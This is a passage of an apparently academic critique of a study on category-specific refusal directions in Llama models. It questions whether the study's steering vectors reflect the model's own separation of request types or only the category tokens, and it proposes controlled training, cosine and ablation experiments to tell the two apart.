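Alagharu and colleagues write that token training "induces" separable category directions. Some separation is unavoidable in a model that writes the tokens correctly. Leaving aside some rescaling, a transformer gives each possible next token a score by taking the dot product of its last activation h with a vector u for that token. The probabilities of two tokens then satisfy

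ln(P₁ / P₂) = (u₁ − u₂) · h.

Suppose the model gives the incomplete token a probability of 0.90 and the safety token 0.01 for the dog question, and the reverse for a question about explosives. The log of the ratio of these probabilities is 4.5 for the first question and −4.5 for the second, so the dot products of their last activations with u₁ − u₂ must differ by 9. Training on the tokens therefore guarantees a linear separation at the end of the network, whatever the model did before.

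Separation in earlier layers would be more informative, but the way in which the published code extracts the vectors raises a further difficulty. According to its description, the code appends the category tokens to the prompts and reads the activations on the final token. If that final token is the category token itself, the activations differ partly because the tokens do. A transformer starts each position with a vector for the token found there, called its embedding, so the difference between a category and the harmless prompts would have two parts:

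difference = (category token's embedding − respond token's embedding) + effect of the prompt and the layers so far

The first part separates the categories even when the prompts are identical. Steering can still work, because a vector that imitates the effect of writing the safety token should produce safety refusals. But the vectors are therefore weak evidence about how the model separates the requests. A researcher could test this by appending the safety token to incomplete requests and checking whether the resulting direction depends on the token or the request.

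Models can develop distinct refusal directions for different categories without being trained on category tokens. The best evidence comes from ordinary models. Joad and colleagues found such directions in Gemma-2-9B-IT, which had no category-token training, as did Khindkar and Povarova. But neither study published cosines between categories for Llama.

Training seems to have created much of the behaviour in Llama. Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 26.5% of the CoCoNot requests, while the token-trained model refused 94.0%. Meta's Instruct model is related to the token-trained model but is not an earlier stage of it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tokens. Still, if an ordinary Llama answers most of these requests, it has few refusals of that kind for a direction to explain. It may already represent that the dog's weight is missing, and training may then have connected that information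 to a refusal.

The mixture could work in related models through a general refusal direction, which exists in models without category tokens and can carry over between versions. The transfer results therefore do not show that those models already had the category directions. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), a refusal direction from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, before any chat training, made a fine-tuned version refuse 85% of inputs, a higher rate than in the base model.

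The same direction worked less well in the Instruct version. The paper suggests that later training on pairs of better and worse replies may have reduced that model's tendency to refuse. A similar difference might explain why Alagharu and colleagues' mixture had such uneven effects in Llama 3 8B Instruct.

To separate the effect of the category tokens from that of the refusal examples, a researcher would need to train two copies of Llama 3 8B on the same requests and replies, one with the tokens and one without. The researcher would record each copy's activations at the last formatting token before the reply, so that neither set includes a label, and then compute the cosine between the refusal directions for every pair of categories. Taking the same measurements before this training would provide a baseline.

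Alagharu and colleagues' code includes a script that compares steering vectors across models by cosine similarity. A high cosine between two models' safety vectors would show that the safety direction survived training. Testing whether the vectors for safety and incomplete requests had moved apart would require the cosine between those two vectors within each model.

| Cosines between categories | What they would suggest |
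|---|---|
| Low before training and in both copies | The model already separated the categories |
| High before training, low in both copies | Training on varied refusals created the separation |
| High before training and in the copy without tokens, low in the copy with tokens | The tokens created it |

Even if all the cosines were low, they would not show whether the model refuses the categories through separate mechanisms. To test this, the researcher would also have to remove one category's direction in each copy and count the remaining refusals in the other categories, as in the ablation experiments on ordinary models. The count would be more informative in the copy with tokens, because the model might still refuse a request but change the label from "safety" to "incomplete".
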